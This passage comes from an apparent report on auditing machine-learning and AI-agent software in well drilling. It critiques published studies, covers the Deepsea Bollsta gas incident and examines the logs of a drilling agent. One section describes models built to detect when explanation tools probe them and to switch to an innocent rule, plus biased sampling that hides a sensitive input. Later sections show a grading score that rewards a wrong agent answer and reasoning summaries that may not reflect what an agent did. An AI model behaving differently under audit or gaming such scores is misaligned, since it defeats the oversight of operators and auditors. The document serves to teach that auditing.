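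A counterfactual method searches for a change that would reverse the output. If the alarm in the torque example sounds at a risk of 0.50, returning flow to its typical value would silence it by lowering the risk to 0.30, and returning torque to its typical value would silence it by lowering the risk to 0.20. Either change is enough, which the shares of 0.35 and 0.25 don't show. *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues, 2025) lists three conditions for a valid counterfactual: it should reflect a causal link between the inputs and the model's output, be realistic, and stay close to the original case. If realism weren't required, a program might suggest doubling a rig's pump rate without any change in pump pressure, which no crew could do.

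### Explanations of kicks, stuck pipe and lost mud

Published drilling studies usually pair a new predictor with one of these methods, and the usefulness of the explanation depends on the quality of the predictor. *Structure-Aware Graph Neural Network with Representation Enhancement and Interpretability* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a kick detector built from 42,814 samples recorded in 10 wells, of which only 829, or about 2 percent, came from kicks. The detector is a neural network that learns how four measurements affect one another: the flow of mud out of the well, the volume in the surface tanks, the pressure where mud enters the pipe, and the hydrocarbons in the returning mud. Xia and colleagues trained it on seven wells and tested it on the other three, which is a stricter test than mixing samples from all 10.

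The basic version was right 73 percent of the time. Adding artificial kick examples and a library of short patterns in the readings, such as a gradual rise in flow, raised accuracy to 75 percent. According to SHAP, patterns in outflow and pressure mattered much more to the predictions than the latest individual readings. An engineer would expect this, because a kick disturbs the well gradually before any single reading looks alarming.

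The accuracy figures are harder to accept. The basic version caught 63 percent of the kick samples, 80 percent of its alarms were correct, and its overall accuracy was 73 percent. Those figures are compatible only if about half of the test samples were kicks, yet Xia and colleagues write that the test wells kept their natural share of kicks. If the same error rates held where kicks made up 2 percent of samples, only about one alarm in 14 would be correct. SHAP can't expose this problem because it produces explanations for false alarms as well as true ones.

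*Stuck Pipe Prediction in Deep Wellbores Drilled in Complex Evaporite Formations* (Amanzhol, 2025), a master's thesis, has a different weakness. It used 610 rows of data from 61 cases in 10 wells. The models had to distinguish normal drilling from stuck pipe and three related problems. A decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, classified all but one of the 244 test rows correctly (99.59 percent). CatBoost, which combines many such trees, made three mistakes.

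Amanzhol shuffled the rows before putting 60 percent into training and 40 percent into testing. Each case has about ten rows, so fewer than one case in a hundred would by chance have all its rows in the same set. In the thesis's sample of the data, all ten rows of a case have the same depth and nearly the same rock and mud values. A model could therefore score very well by matching test rows to training rows from the same case. The thesis also reports five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set, but that doesn't help if rows from one case still land in different fifths. A fair test would keep whole wells out of training, as Xia and colleagues did.

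For stuck pipe, SHAP ranked the salt content of the rock, the rotation speed and the flow rate highest. Salt is a plausible cause because it can slowly flow into the hole and grip the pipe. But salt content barely changes within a case, so it could also help the model recognize the case. Amanzhol notes that rotation speed falls when the pipe can no longer turn freely, so the model may be detecting a pipe that is already sticking rather than predicting that it will stick. Such a model could still provide a useful alarm, but it would give the driller less time to respond.

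In *Explainable Probabilistic Machine Learning for Predicting Drilling Fluid Loss of Circulation*, Damarla and Zhu (2025) studied lost circulation, the escape of drilling mud into the rock. They applied Gaussian process regression, which gives a range of uncertainty with each prediction, to 2,820 samples from Iran's Marun field, each with 18 inputs. They report that predictions on test data closely matched the measured losses, but they show this only in charts, without a summary error figure. The range widened for samples unlike the training data, as an engineer would want.

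Damarla and Zhu ran LIME on each test sample and averaged the results. The share of solids in the mud ranked first, its viscosity second, and the well's east–west map coordinate third. A coordinate can't cause mud to leak away, but it may stand in for fractured rock in one part of the field or simply identify particular wells. In either case, the model could fail in a new location. LIME was useful here because it revealed the model's reliance on the coordinate, but Damarla and Zhu don't discuss this. Their conclusion lists flow rate among the highly important inputs, although it ranks 16th of 18.

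Their table of results also contains an error. For each input, it gives the average size of the effect and the average effect with its sign. The signed average can never be larger in size than the unsigned one, yet for rotation speed the signed average is −0.59 and the unsigned one is 0.25. Both columns run from highest to lowest, which suggests that someone sorted them separately and matched the signed averages to the wrong inputs. If so, an engineer can't use the table to tell which inputs raise the predicted loss and which lower it.

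None of these three studies tested whether its explanations were faithful to the model. Xia and colleagues and Damarla and Zhu judged theirs by agreement with engineering knowledge, while Amanzhol also compared SHAP with another measure of importance. Agreement with what engineers expect shows only that an explanation is plausible. A better test would be to replace the highest-ranked inputs with typical values and check whether the prediction changes more than when randomly chosen inputs are replaced. Researchers could also deliberately add a false clue to the training data, confirm that the model uses it, and check whether SHAP or LIME reveals it.

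### When readings rise and fall together

Drilling measurements are rarely independent. Faster pumping raises both the flow and the pressure in the pipe, and Xia and colleagues found strong correlations among the flow readings, the pressure readings and the tank volume. These correlations make it unclear which input is responsible for a prediction.

A model that uses flow and ignores pressure might predict a risk of 0.10 at a typical flow and 0.50 at the current flow. One version of SHAP changes each input separately, so it assigns the full 0.40 difference to flow and nothing to pressure. Another version fills in missing inputs with values that normally accompany the known readings. If the flow can always be determined from the pressure, knowing either one is enough to predict 0.50, so each receives 0.20 even though the model never uses pressure.

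*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen et al., 2020) argues that the right version of SHAP depends on the purpose. An auditor who wants to know whether the software uses a forbidden input should choose the version that is true to the model. An engineer studying the well might prefer the version that is true to the data, because pressure carries information about the flow. If a report mentions only "SHAP", readers can't tell which question it answers.

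However, the first version changes inputs separately, so it creates combinations that could never occur, such as pumps at full speed with no pressure in the pipe. The model has never trained on such combinations, so its output for them may be meaningless, but SHAP still includes that output in its average.

One remedy is to treat related readings as a group and give the group a single share. The result is more stable, but the engineer can no longer tell from it which sensor to check. Another is to add a diagram of what causes what. *Interpretability and causal discovery of the machine learning models* (2022) did this for wells that produce gas from coal, and reports more specific trends for each factor than ordinary SHAP gives. The improvement depends on the diagram being correct. If it shows torque causing cuttings to build up, when the cuttings actually cause the torque, the new attributions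 will be more convincing but wrong.

### Why methods disagree

Magzoub and colleagues found that weight on bit dominated their predictions of drilling speed, but their models ranked the other inputs differently. SHAP can be working correctly when this happens, because two models can make similar predictions in different ways and a faithful explanation should reflect that. A ranking from one model is therefore poor evidence about the rock or the rig.

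Disagreement between explanation methods is more troubling when they explain the same model. Amanzhol compared SHAP with a measure of how much a model's error grows without a given input. For stuck pipe, both methods ranked salt, rotation speed and flow among the most important inputs. SHAP also ranked clay content and depth highly, while the other measure favored mud weight and the mud's tendency to gel. An engineer who saw only the second list might focus on adjusting the mud.

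Chowdhury and colleagues went further and tested their explanations. Their work is about choosing where to explore, rather than drilling operations. They used a database of more than 200 drilled prospects, in which specialists had scored signs of oil and gas in seismic data. They trained models on these scores to predict whether a prospect contained oil or gas, and explained the predictions with LIME and SHAP. They then measured how necessary each input was by changing it and counting how often the output changed. To measure how sufficient an input was, they took cases with the opposite output to a reference case, gave them the reference case's value for that input, and counted how often their output switched to match.

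In the torque example, with the alarm set at 0.50, torque and flow are equally necessary because returning either to normal silences the alarm. Neither is sufficient, since torque alone gives only 0.30 and flow alone only 0.20. SHAP still ranks torque higher. Chowdhury and colleagues likewise found that some inputs LIME or SHAP ranked above others in the exploration data did not rank in the same order for necessity or sufficiency.

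Their scores also come from changing one input at a time as though the inputs were independent, so they have the same difficulty as SHAP with correlated readings. They can't show which method is right in general, but they replace "Is this input important?" with questions precise enough to answer.

### Hiding what a model really uses

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that someone can also deliberately build a model to produce innocent-looking explanations. They exploited the unrealistic combinations of inputs that LIME and SHAP both create.

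Suppose a service company sells a model that recommends drilling tools and secretly favours the company's own. The company adds a detector that distinguishes real readings from artificially altered ones. When the readings are altered, the model stops favouring the company's tools and switches to a harmless rule based on rock hardness. LIME and SHAP test the model mainly on altered readings, so their explanations will point to rock hardness.

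Slack and colleagues demonstrated the trick on data about criminal records, crime rates and credit. Their models based decisions on a sensitive characteristic such as race, but the explanations often pointed to irrelevant inputs. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP. An operator therefore can't clear a vendor's model by looking at SHAP charts alone, though the work doesn't show that any drilling vendor disguises its models this way.

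Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja replied in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (2021), where they found that better sampling made both LIME and SHAP more robust. The title refers to Volkswagen's cars, whose software recognized emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. If the altered readings look like real ones, the detector can no longer tell them apart. Generating realistic readings requires good data about normal operations, which an operator with many wells may have and an outside auditor may not.

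An explanation can be misleading even when no one has altered the model. In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge and colleagues (2023) made a sensitive input look less important by selecting the background data, the cases against which a prediction is compared, in a way that was hard to detect. The auditor should therefore choose the background data, or at least draw them at random from the complete records, instead of accepting a sample from the vendor.

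### What attribution cannot guarantee

Even with an honest vendor and independent inputs, one limit would remain. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its shares add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline. It is linear if its shares for the sum of two models equal the sum of its shares for each model. SHAP has both properties, which people often present as strengths.

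Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for reasonably flexible models, including neural networks, such methods can do no better than random guessing on some basic questions, like whether a small increase in an input would raise or lower the output.

Suppose a model predicts drilling trouble from mud weight alone, and gives a risk of 0.40 at 12.5 pounds per gallon against an average of 0.25. A complete method has to assign mud weight the whole difference, 0.15. At 12.5, the predicted risk might be rising with mud weight because the mud is close to cracking the rock, or falling because the mud is only just heavy enough to hold back gas. The share is 0.15 in both cases, but the engineer would need to lower the mud weight in the first and raise it in the second.

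The theorem proves only that attribution can fail, and it doesn't apply to models simple enough for their shape to be known in advance. If an engineer knows that predicted risk rises in a straight line with torque, a positive share for torque means that torque is above its average. This is one reason to use models that people can read directly.

Bilodeau and colleagues also suggest a way around the problem, which is to choose a specific question and run the model repeatedly to answer it. To learn whether heavier mud would raise the predicted risk, the engineer can run the model at mud weights of 12.4 and 12.6. These two extra runs answer the question better than any division of the 0.15 among the inputs, provided that the engineer has access to the model and changes any related inputs realistically.

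### What an auditor can learn from attributions

Attribution helps an auditor decide where to look. If the predicted risk jumps from 0.10 to 0.70 within a minute, nearly all of the rise comes from torque, and nothing else on the rig has changed, someone should check the torque sensor. This works best for faults that set off alarms. A flow sensor that has frozen at a normal value is more dangerous because it can hide a kick. Its reading looks ordinary, so its attribution may be close to zero or even negative, and the explanation gives no sign that anything is wrong.

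Attribution can also expose leaked variables, inputs that reveal the answer during testing but won't help on a real well. A typical example is a field that someone fills in only after the pipe has stuck. In Amanzhol's thesis, the type of operation under way ranked second among the inputs for "overpull", when pulling the pipe upward takes unusual force. Crews notice overpull when they are pulling pipe, so the model may partly be detecting that activity rather than predicting trouble. The map coordinate in the Marun study raises a similar suspicion. *Explainable Machine Learning for Hydrocarbon Prospect Risking* (2022) proposes using LIME to trace wrong predictions to odd patterns or faulty training data. After an auditor identifies a suspect input, the next step is to retrain the model without it and test the model on wells not used in training.

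Auditors can also use attributions to compare versions of a system. As Havtil's staff found, suppliers sometimes change a system without telling the buyer. An auditor can keep a few hundred past cases, run them through each new version, and compare the attributions as well as the predictions. If the accuracy stays the same but the weight shifts from pressure to depth, the auditor has a reason to question the supplier. The comparison is fair only if the background data and settings stay the same. KernelSHAP and LIME also rely on random samples, so the auditor needs to know how much their results vary between runs on the same version.

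It is harder to show that a model ignores a forbidden input than to show that it uses one. If the auditor changes only that input and the prediction changes, the model uses it. If the explanation gives the input a share of zero, the model may still be getting the same information from a correlated input, or someone may have built it to hide its use of the forbidden input, as in the experiments by Slack and colleagues.

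An attribution assigns shares only to inputs the model received, so it can't show that the model lacked the latest pressure test or data on a weak layer higher up the hole. It also doesn't establish that the prediction is right, that a proposed action will work, or that the right person approved it. An investigator who wants to use an attribution as evidence needs the background data and settings used to produce it.

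An agent adds a step after the prediction. It might call a stuck-pipe predictor, receive a risk of 0.70 with shares for torque and flow, and pass these to the engineer with a recommendation to change the mud weight. The shares may accurately describe how the predictor reached 0.70, but they don't explain why the agent recommended changing the mud weight.

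## Checking a recommendation without opening the model

A drilling engineer who can't find out how an agent arrived at 12.5 pounds per gallon can still calculate what mud of that weight would do to the well. The pressure formula given earlier applies to a still column of mud. While the pumps run, the mud also has to push its way up the annulus, the gap between the pipe and the wall of the well, and friction there adds to the pressure at the bottom. Engineers express the total as an equivalent circulating density, which is the weight of still mud that would exert the same pressure:

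equivalent circulating density = mud weight + annular pressure loss ÷ (0.052 × vertical depth)

Suppose the well is 10,000 feet deep, friction adds 260 pounds per square inch, and the rock cracks at a mud weight equivalent to 12.8 pounds per gallon. Friction adds the equivalent of 260 ÷ 520, or 0.5 pounds per gallon, so mud of 12.5 pounds per gallon acts like mud of 13.0 whenever the pumps run. The pressure at the bottom would be 6,760 pounds per square inch, which is 104 more than the rock can take. The engineer rejects the recommendation without learning anything about the model.

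The engineer can test the alternatives in the same way, using the estimated pore pressure of 12.2 as the lower limit.

| Mud weight | Pumps off | Pumps on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.5 | Fluid can enter the well when the pumps stop |
| 12.3 | 12.3 | 12.8 | The mud is at the cracking limit, with no margin |
| 12.5 | 12.5 | 13.0 | The rock cracks when the pumps run |

None of these mud weights leaves much margin, because the gap between the two limits is 0.6 and pumping uses 0.5 of it. The crew could pump more slowly, though slower mud carries less broken rock out of the hole. With managed pressure drilling, the crew could keep the 12.0 mud and apply 260 pounds per square inch from the surface whenever the pumps stop, which would hold the bottom of the well at 12.5 throughout. If the agent compared only mud weights, it missed this option.

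### Limits, physics models and uncertainty ranges

A company can build this calculation into a hard operating limit that separate software applies to every recommendation, regardless of the agent's reasons. Here the limit would block any mud weight with an equivalent circulating density above 12.8. Anyone can retrace the calculation, but it is reliable only if the inputs are correct. Suppose the well slants, so that it is 17,000 feet long but still only 10,000 feet deep. If someone enters the length instead of the depth, friction appears to add only 0.29, the total comes to 12.79, and the software approves the mud that would crack the rock.

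The limit of 12.8 could also be wrong, especially if a language model took it from an old report. Menke, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning cannot decarbonise the subsurface until it can be audited*, consider a similar problem in carbon storage, hydrogen storage and geothermal energy. They want every value a language model extracts from a document to link to its source passage, and they want a person to verify the value before anyone uses it in a decision.

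An independent physics model can check the friction figure by calculating it from the pump rate, the thickness of the mud and the size of the hole. But if broken rock has partly blocked the annulus, a model of a clean hole might give a loss of 260 pounds per square inch when the true loss is 400. Friction would then add 0.77, and even mud of 12.1 would exceed the limit. A pressure sensor near the bit could reveal the difference, but engineers can hide it by adjusting the wrong part of the model until the result matches the sensor. Menke and colleagues warn that a model can match observations while misrepresenting the process behind them. A second model adds little protection if it uses data from the same faulty sensor as the first.

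An uncertainty estimate replaces a single figure with a range, such as a pore pressure between 12.0 and 12.4. If the software gives 90 percent ranges, about 90 percent of them should contain the true value. An engineer can check this against later measurements without opening the model. If only 60 percent do, the ranges are too narrow and the crew needs a wider margin. Physics models can have this fault too. In the FluidFlower study, described by Menke and colleagues, several research groups forecast the results of a laboratory experiment without seeing them. For most quantities the groups' ranges did not overlap, so they couldn't all have been right.

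Conformal prediction, a popular way to produce such ranges, uses the model's errors on past cases. If 90 percent of past errors were smaller than 0.2 pounds per gallon, the software adds and subtracts 0.2 from each new estimate. The method works with any model, however opaque, but it guarantees accuracy only on average across all cases. If one case in nine involves difficult rock, ranges that are right 50 percent of the time there and 95 percent of the time in familiar rock still average 90 percent. The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the old ones, so a new rock formation can invalidate it. A faulty sensor that shifts the estimate also shifts the range.

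### How a wrong reading passed every check on the Deepsea Bollsta

An incident off Norway in September 2025, which did not involve AI, shows how one bad input can defeat several checks. Equinor was using the rig Deepsea Bollsta to permanently plug an old well on the Troll field. The crew had to cut a steel casing about 160 metres below the seabed, and the cut would release any gas that had collected behind it.

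Baker Hughes ran a tool that sends sound waves into the casing and measures the acoustic impedance of the material behind it, which is the material's density multiplied by the speed of sound in it. Gas has a lower impedance than liquid. The crew calibrated the tool at a depth where they expected liquid. Havtil later found that gas filled the space behind the casing from the top of the well down to about 648 metres, including the whole calibration interval.

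The readings were too low for liquid, which was a warning sign. According to Equinor's *Well Control Incident Troll Q-21* (2026), the vendor's procedure then called for switching off a constant that corrects for the curvature of the casing. This raised the readings by about 1.4 units. The crew expected liquid to read 1.6, so the change was enough to make gas look like liquid. Equinor reports that the readings now fell within the expected range for liquid, but Havtil's investigation found that they were still just outside the quality range and that Equinor accepted them anyway.

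The onshore specialists who interpreted the data concluded that there was no gas. They had no tool that could detect the error and didn't know that anyone could switch the constant off. Equinor's technology qualification had covered the sensor, which worked, but not the algorithms or manuals used to turn its signal into a reading.

Equinor had a hard limit that could still have protected the rig. If an operation risked releasing oil or gas and the blowout preventer could not close in time, the crew had to close it beforehand. The planners reasoned that the log showed no gas, so there was no risk and the rule did not apply. This made the rule depend on the log, when it should have protected the rig if the log was wrong. When someone asked about the open preventer during a review of the procedure, the reviewers relied on the log again.

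Minutes after the cutting began, water and gas burst onto the rig. The valve the crew used to close the well normally takes about 45 seconds to shut, and the gas reached the rig before the valve had closed. About 930 kilograms of gas escaped, and one of the 114 people aboard suffered minor injuries. Equinor calculated a 1.3 percent chance of ignition in the room where the rig sieves rock from the mud, and judged that ignition was unlikely even under slightly different circumstances. Havtil disagrees, and says that in such circumstances the gas could have ignited and killed people.

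A pressure reading from behind the casing would have been a good independent check, but this well had no way to take one. Havtil criticized the rig's owner, Odfjell Drilling, for not using pressure data, but those data were differences in air pressure between rooms on the rig. They could have shown that a door would be hard to open in an escape, but couldn't have been used to correct the log.

Better evidence was available from other Troll wells, where people had seen gas behind the same size of casing, but Equinor's planners didn't know this. They could also have treated the failed calibration as a sign that the assumption of liquid was wrong. Equinor now requires crews to close the preventer during all shallow cuts, as OE Digital's *Equinor Implements New BOP Rule After Deepsea Bollsta Gas Incident* (2026) reports, so a mistaken log can no longer lead them to leave it open.

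### Would a readable model be safer?

Engineers would depend less on outside checks if they could read the model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that companies should build interpretable models for these decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. An interpretable model has a form that people can follow, or one that obeys known facts about its subject. It might be a short list of if-then rules, or an additive model, which uses a separate curve for each input and adds up the results. An engineer could check the mud-weight curve to confirm that the predicted risk of cracking the rock never falls as the mud gets heavier.

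Rudin objects to explaining opaque models mainly because the explanations cannot be completely faithful. If an explanation always matched the model, the company could use the explanation and discard the model. If it matches 90 percent of the time, the user doesn't know whether the current case is in the other 10 percent.

Rudin also argues that opaque models are hard to combine with outside knowledge. An engineer may know that a neighbouring well lost mud at the same depth, but can't tell whether the model has accounted for this. Her own example is COMPAS, a commercial model that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and she suspects that many judges don't know this. COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If people mistype 1 percent of them, about 73 percent of defendants will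 have at least one error in their data.

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate, particularly when the data are tables of meaningful measurements, as most drilling data are. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent on a fixed set of data. The larger gains came from interpreting the results and correcting mistakes in the data.

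Later studies mostly find that readable models lose little or no accuracy. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested an explainable boosting machine, a readable model built from curves like those described above, on 88,413 people. It scored 0.8430, against 0.8440 for an opaque model. The readable model needed a tenth of a second of computing to make its predictions, and the opaque model needed 1,154 seconds. A 2025 review, *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, describes a comparison on 16 pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were only modestly more accurate.

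Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, give the strongest reply to Rudin. Across 13 datasets, their opaque models averaged 0.917 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. An additive model scored 0.900, and a predictor built entirely from SHAP explanations of the opaque models scored 0.895. They argue from these figures that a company can keep the accuracy of an opaque model and still learn from explanations nearly everything the additive model would show.

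The result is less reassuring for an engineer with one well to drill. The predictor built from SHAP reproduced only about 80 percent of the variation in the opaque models' outputs. It did nearly as well as those models overall but often gave different answers in individual cases, which supports Rudin's point about faithfulness. Selbæk and Hammer say the debate isn't settled by their scores, which don't measure how easily people can audit or contest a decision.

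*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and methods that search for a formula usually performed best at predicting a quantity, such as drilling speed. No method was consistently best for yes-or-no questions, such as whether the pipe will stick. None of these comparisons used drilling data, so a company has to run its own. A readable model can also help expose a flawed test. For example, an engineer could read the decision tree in Amanzhol's stuck-pipe thesis to check whether it used depth to identify individual cases.

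Rudin's argument applies less well to agents, because a short list of rules can't interpret a daily drilling report. A company could still use the language model for the text and have it call a readable model for the numbers. Vendors may resist because, as Rudin points out, a simple model that anyone can copy is hard to sell. Even a rule as easy to follow as the one that separated gas from liquid on the Deepsea Bollsta doesn't correct bad data.

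### Testing on past wells, in simulators and beside the crew

An operator can also test a system by its behaviour, and replay is the cheapest way to start. Engineers feed the software the recorded data from a finished well, in the original order, and compare its output with what happened. The software must receive only the data the crew had at the time. Records often contain later corrections, and a depth or pore pressure revised after a kick would reveal the outcome. The software also must not have been trained on data from that well.

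Replay works well for predictions. If the software estimated a pore pressure of 12.2 and a later measurement gave 12.6, the estimate was wrong by 0.4. Replay works less well for recommendations, because the recording shows only what followed from the crew's own choice.

Engineers can carry out a recommendation in a simulator and see the result. They can also create a kick, freeze a flow sensor or cut off the data halfway through, which they would not do to a real well. The result depends on the simulator's equations. If the pumps in the simulator always clear the hole of broken rock, an agent can pass every test while recommending a pump rate that would leave rock behind in a real well. An agent trained in the same simulator may also have learned to exploit its errors. Menke and colleagues ask anyone who substitutes simulations for field tests to state which features should carry over to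 the real site and which are simplifications.

In silent operation, the software runs on a live well but the crew doesn't see its output. This tests conditions that recordings and simulators tend to leave out, such as late data, a newly replaced sensor, or renamed data channels. Engineers should store each recommendation before the outcome is known, so nobody can revise it afterwards. If the crew does something other than what the software recommended, silent operation, like replay, can't show what would have happened if they had followed the recommendation. It also can't show how the crew would respond to the advice, and it may take years to encounter a serious kick.

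### What 2,995 trials without an error can prove

Suppose a system makes an error in one trial out of 1,000. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without an error is 0.999 multiplied by itself n times. That chance first falls below 5 percent at 2,995 trials. If a system completes 2,995 trials without an error, engineers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that its error rate is below 1 in 1,000. The general formula for a maximum error rate p is

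n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), or roughly 3 ÷ p

A single error during the test raises the requirement to about 4,740 trials.

The trials must be independent, but drilling data seldom are. A system that makes one prediction per second produces 2,995 in 50 minutes, but they all concern the same rock, sensors and crew. If errors tend to affect a whole well at once, testing on ten wells is closer to ten trials than to thousands. Ten trials without an error are consistent with an error rate of up to 26 percent.

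Rare events are also hard to test because most trials don't include one. Suppose engineers test a kick alarm for 2,995 hours and a kick starts about once every 1,000 hours. The test will contain about three kicks, and even if the alarm catches all of them, the data are consistent with an alarm that misses up to 63 percent of kicks. To show that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000, engineers would need 2,995 independent kicks, which no operator could responsibly collect from live wells. Simulated kicks can substitute for real ones only to the extent that they resemble them.

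The calculation also assumes that future wells will resemble the test wells. If the next well enters a formation that none of the test wells passed through, the 2,995 trials provide little evidence about that well, and adding more trials in the formations already tested doesn't help.

Menke and colleagues compare this with weather forecasting, where forecasters can check their models against millions of outcomes a day. Subsurface engineers may have only a handful of outcomes, which arrive slowly and have several possible causes. Menke and colleagues therefore want developers to state the rocks and operating conditions in which the evidence supports a model, and they want the software to switch to a trusted simulator or a cautious default outside those conditions. For the mud-weight agent, this could mean making no recommendation in an untested formation and leaving the engineer to work from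 the density calculation.

### Judging a model by the decisions it leads to

Even an accurate count of errors treats all errors alike. Suppose two models estimate pore pressure on ten wells, and the crew always uses mud 0.3 pounds per gallon heavier than the estimate. One model's estimate is 0.05 too low on nine wells and 0.6 too low on the tenth, for an average error of about 0.1. The other's is 0.2 too low on every well, which is always within the crew's margin. The first model's average error is about half as large, but following it would make the mud too light on the tenth well, which could allow a kick.

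Menke and colleagues argue that engineers should judge subsurface models by how they affect decisions. In one test they propose, participants forecast the highest rate at which a site can inject fluid while keeping the pressure near a fault below a limit. Organizers would then compare each forecast with withheld results and penalize both breaking the limit and being needlessly cautious. The second penalty is needed because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by recommending no injection.

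A drilling version could count the times a recommended mud weight would have let fluid into the well (a kick) or cracked the rock, along with the rig time lost to unnecessary changes. The operator would have to decide how many hours of rig time it would give up to avoid one kick. Operators could reasonably give different answers and so prefer different models.

The same approach helps engineers decide what to measure next. In the example at the start of this section, mud of 12.5 acts like 13.0 when the pumps run. If the fracture limit is between 12.6 and 12.9, a more precise figure won't make the recommendation acceptable, however much it improves the model's accuracy score. If the limit could be as high as 13.2, a new pressure test might lead engineers to accept the recommendation and be worth the rig time.

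Menke and colleagues acknowledge that some decisions can't be scored because their outcomes take too long to appear. Nobody can wait centuries to see whether stored carbon dioxide leaks, for example. Drilling engineers often learn within days whether the mud weight they chose worked, but they don't learn how other mud weights would have performed.

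## What an agent's stated reasons and activity records show

The density calculation can show that mud of 12.5 pounds per gallon would crack the rock, but not where the agent got that figure. Language-model agents can supply more evidence about that than older software because they work in steps and produce text along the way. The evidence consists of logs of each step, recorded by ordinary software, and text from the model, which is less reliable.

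### How a drilling agent answers a question

*TADI* (Lu, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about Volve, a Norwegian field that produced about 63 million barrels of oil between 2008 and 2016. Equinor has published the field's data, and the agent can search 1,759 daily drilling reports along with sensor measurements, production figures and geological records. It analyzes wells finished years ago and has no connection to a rig.

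A small OpenAI language model plans the work and writes the answer. It can call 12 tools, which are conventional programs that contain Lu's drilling rules. One compares two wells, for example, and another retrieves passages from the daily reports. In one run, Lu asked for the main operational problems on a well called 15/9-F-11 T2 and their likely causes:

1. The software sent the model the question with 168 lines of instructions, which describe the database and suggest tools for each type of question.
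2. The model chose a tool that detects problems. The tool searched the database, marked 119 of the well's 493 recorded activities (24.1 percent) as problems, and sorted them by type. Equipment repair was the most common, with 49.
3. The model received these results as 11,870 characters of text. It then called a second tool to retrieve the daily reports from March 24 to May 15, 2013.
4. The model wrote its answer. It singled out a bearing failure in the crown block, the set of pulleys at the top of the rig, and quoted the daily report in which the crew prepared to pull the pipe out of the hole.

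After each result, the model can either call another tool or answer, up to a limit of 10 rounds.

Because the steps are visible, an engineer can question each one. The figure of 119 depends on a rule that looks for certain activity codes and for keywords in the crew's comments. Lu warns that a keyword search can mistake "kick off", a routine drilling term, for a kick. The 24.1 percent is a share of activities, not of rig time, and some activities take much longer than others.

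The reasoning about causes is weaker. Lu concludes that mud weight was not a primary cause because it averaged 1.323 grams per cubic centimetre on problem days and 1.336 on normal days, a difference of about 0.1 pounds per gallon. But many of the problems were equipment repairs, which mud weight would rarely cause, so a few problems that it did cause might not noticeably change the average.

### A perfect score for a wrong answer

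Lu proposes an Evidence Grounding Score to measure how well an answer cites its evidence:

score = ⅓ × (M + Q + S ÷ 6)

M is 1 if the answer contains a number with a drilling unit, such as metres, and 0 otherwise. Q is 1 if the answer quotes a daily report and gives the well and date, and 0 otherwise. S is the fraction of six required headings that appear, including "Reasoning" and "Assumptions". An answer with a unit, a quotation and all six headings scores ⅓ × (1 + 1 + 1) = 1.0, even if the number is wrong and the quotation is irrelevant. A correct answer with a unit, five headings and no quotation scores 0.61.

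Another of Lu's runs shows how this could happen. The agent had to divide the same well into sections by hole size, and its tool put the start of the 8.5-inch section at 2,907 metres. But the daily report the agent retrieved as evidence describes a crew lowering an 8.5-inch drilling assembly to the bottom of the hole at 2,577 metres, then drilling to 2,907, so the section seems to have started about 330 metres higher. The tool may have used the depth at the end of the day on which the hole size changed. Lu doesn't discuss the discrepancy, and reports that the final answer had all six headings, measurements and dated quotations. If the answer repeated the tool's figure, it received full marks despite the error.

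A better automated check would compare every number in an answer with the tool results. It would catch a figure the model invented but miss this error, because the tool supplied 2,907. To catch that, someone has to read the quotation and notice that it contradicts the number. Lu acknowledges that the score can't replace human judgment of whether an answer is correct.

Lu also predicts how the agent would perform without some of its parts, and expects the full system to outperform a language model with no tools and a simpler system that only retrieves documents. Lu did not run these comparisons. The 95 automated tests check the code and tools rather than the quality of the agent's answers, and Lu leaves expert scoring of 130 test questions to future work. The paper's main conclusion, that well-designed tools matter more than larger models, is therefore still a hypothesis. The runs show that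 an agent can find relevant evidence in a large drilling archive, but not how often its answers are right.

### Three kinds of evidence

An auditor who asks why an agent recommended something may receive an activity record, the model's written reasoning, or an explanation that someone requested afterwards.

The software around the model can log each tool call as it happens, and this activity record, if complete, is the best evidence of what the agent did. TADI's optional log keeps only the first 500 characters of each tool result, which is about 4 percent of the text that listed the 119 problems. An investigator with that log would know which tool ran but would not see most of what the model read.

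Lu says the second tool call covered 53 daily summaries, but also that the tool returns at most 15 summaries and 15 activities per call. In the run about hole sizes, one call supposedly covered 22 summaries and 208 activities in 7,916 characters, or about 34 characters each. The model probably saw the text of only some of these entries. A full log, including the missing text, would settle the question.

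A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before it acts or answers, and customers may not receive all of it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions of software developers using coding agents. Only 670 sessions contained any separate reasoning text, and its median length was 40 characters, which suggests that the text was a summary of the reasoning. An operator could store everything a vendor sends and still not have the model's reasoning.

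When asked to explain a recommendation it has already made, a model writes a new explanation from the conversation so far, and may have no other information about how it reached the recommendation. The summary an agent writes at the end of a job has the same weakness. Kwantis's drilling assistant shows users which data it is retrieving as it works, which is closer to an activity record. Fabio Concina, the company's head of AI, told Whitfield that the model sometimes selects the wrong tool. A log of tool calls would reveal that mistake even if a well-written explanation hid it.

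### Does written reasoning give the real reason?

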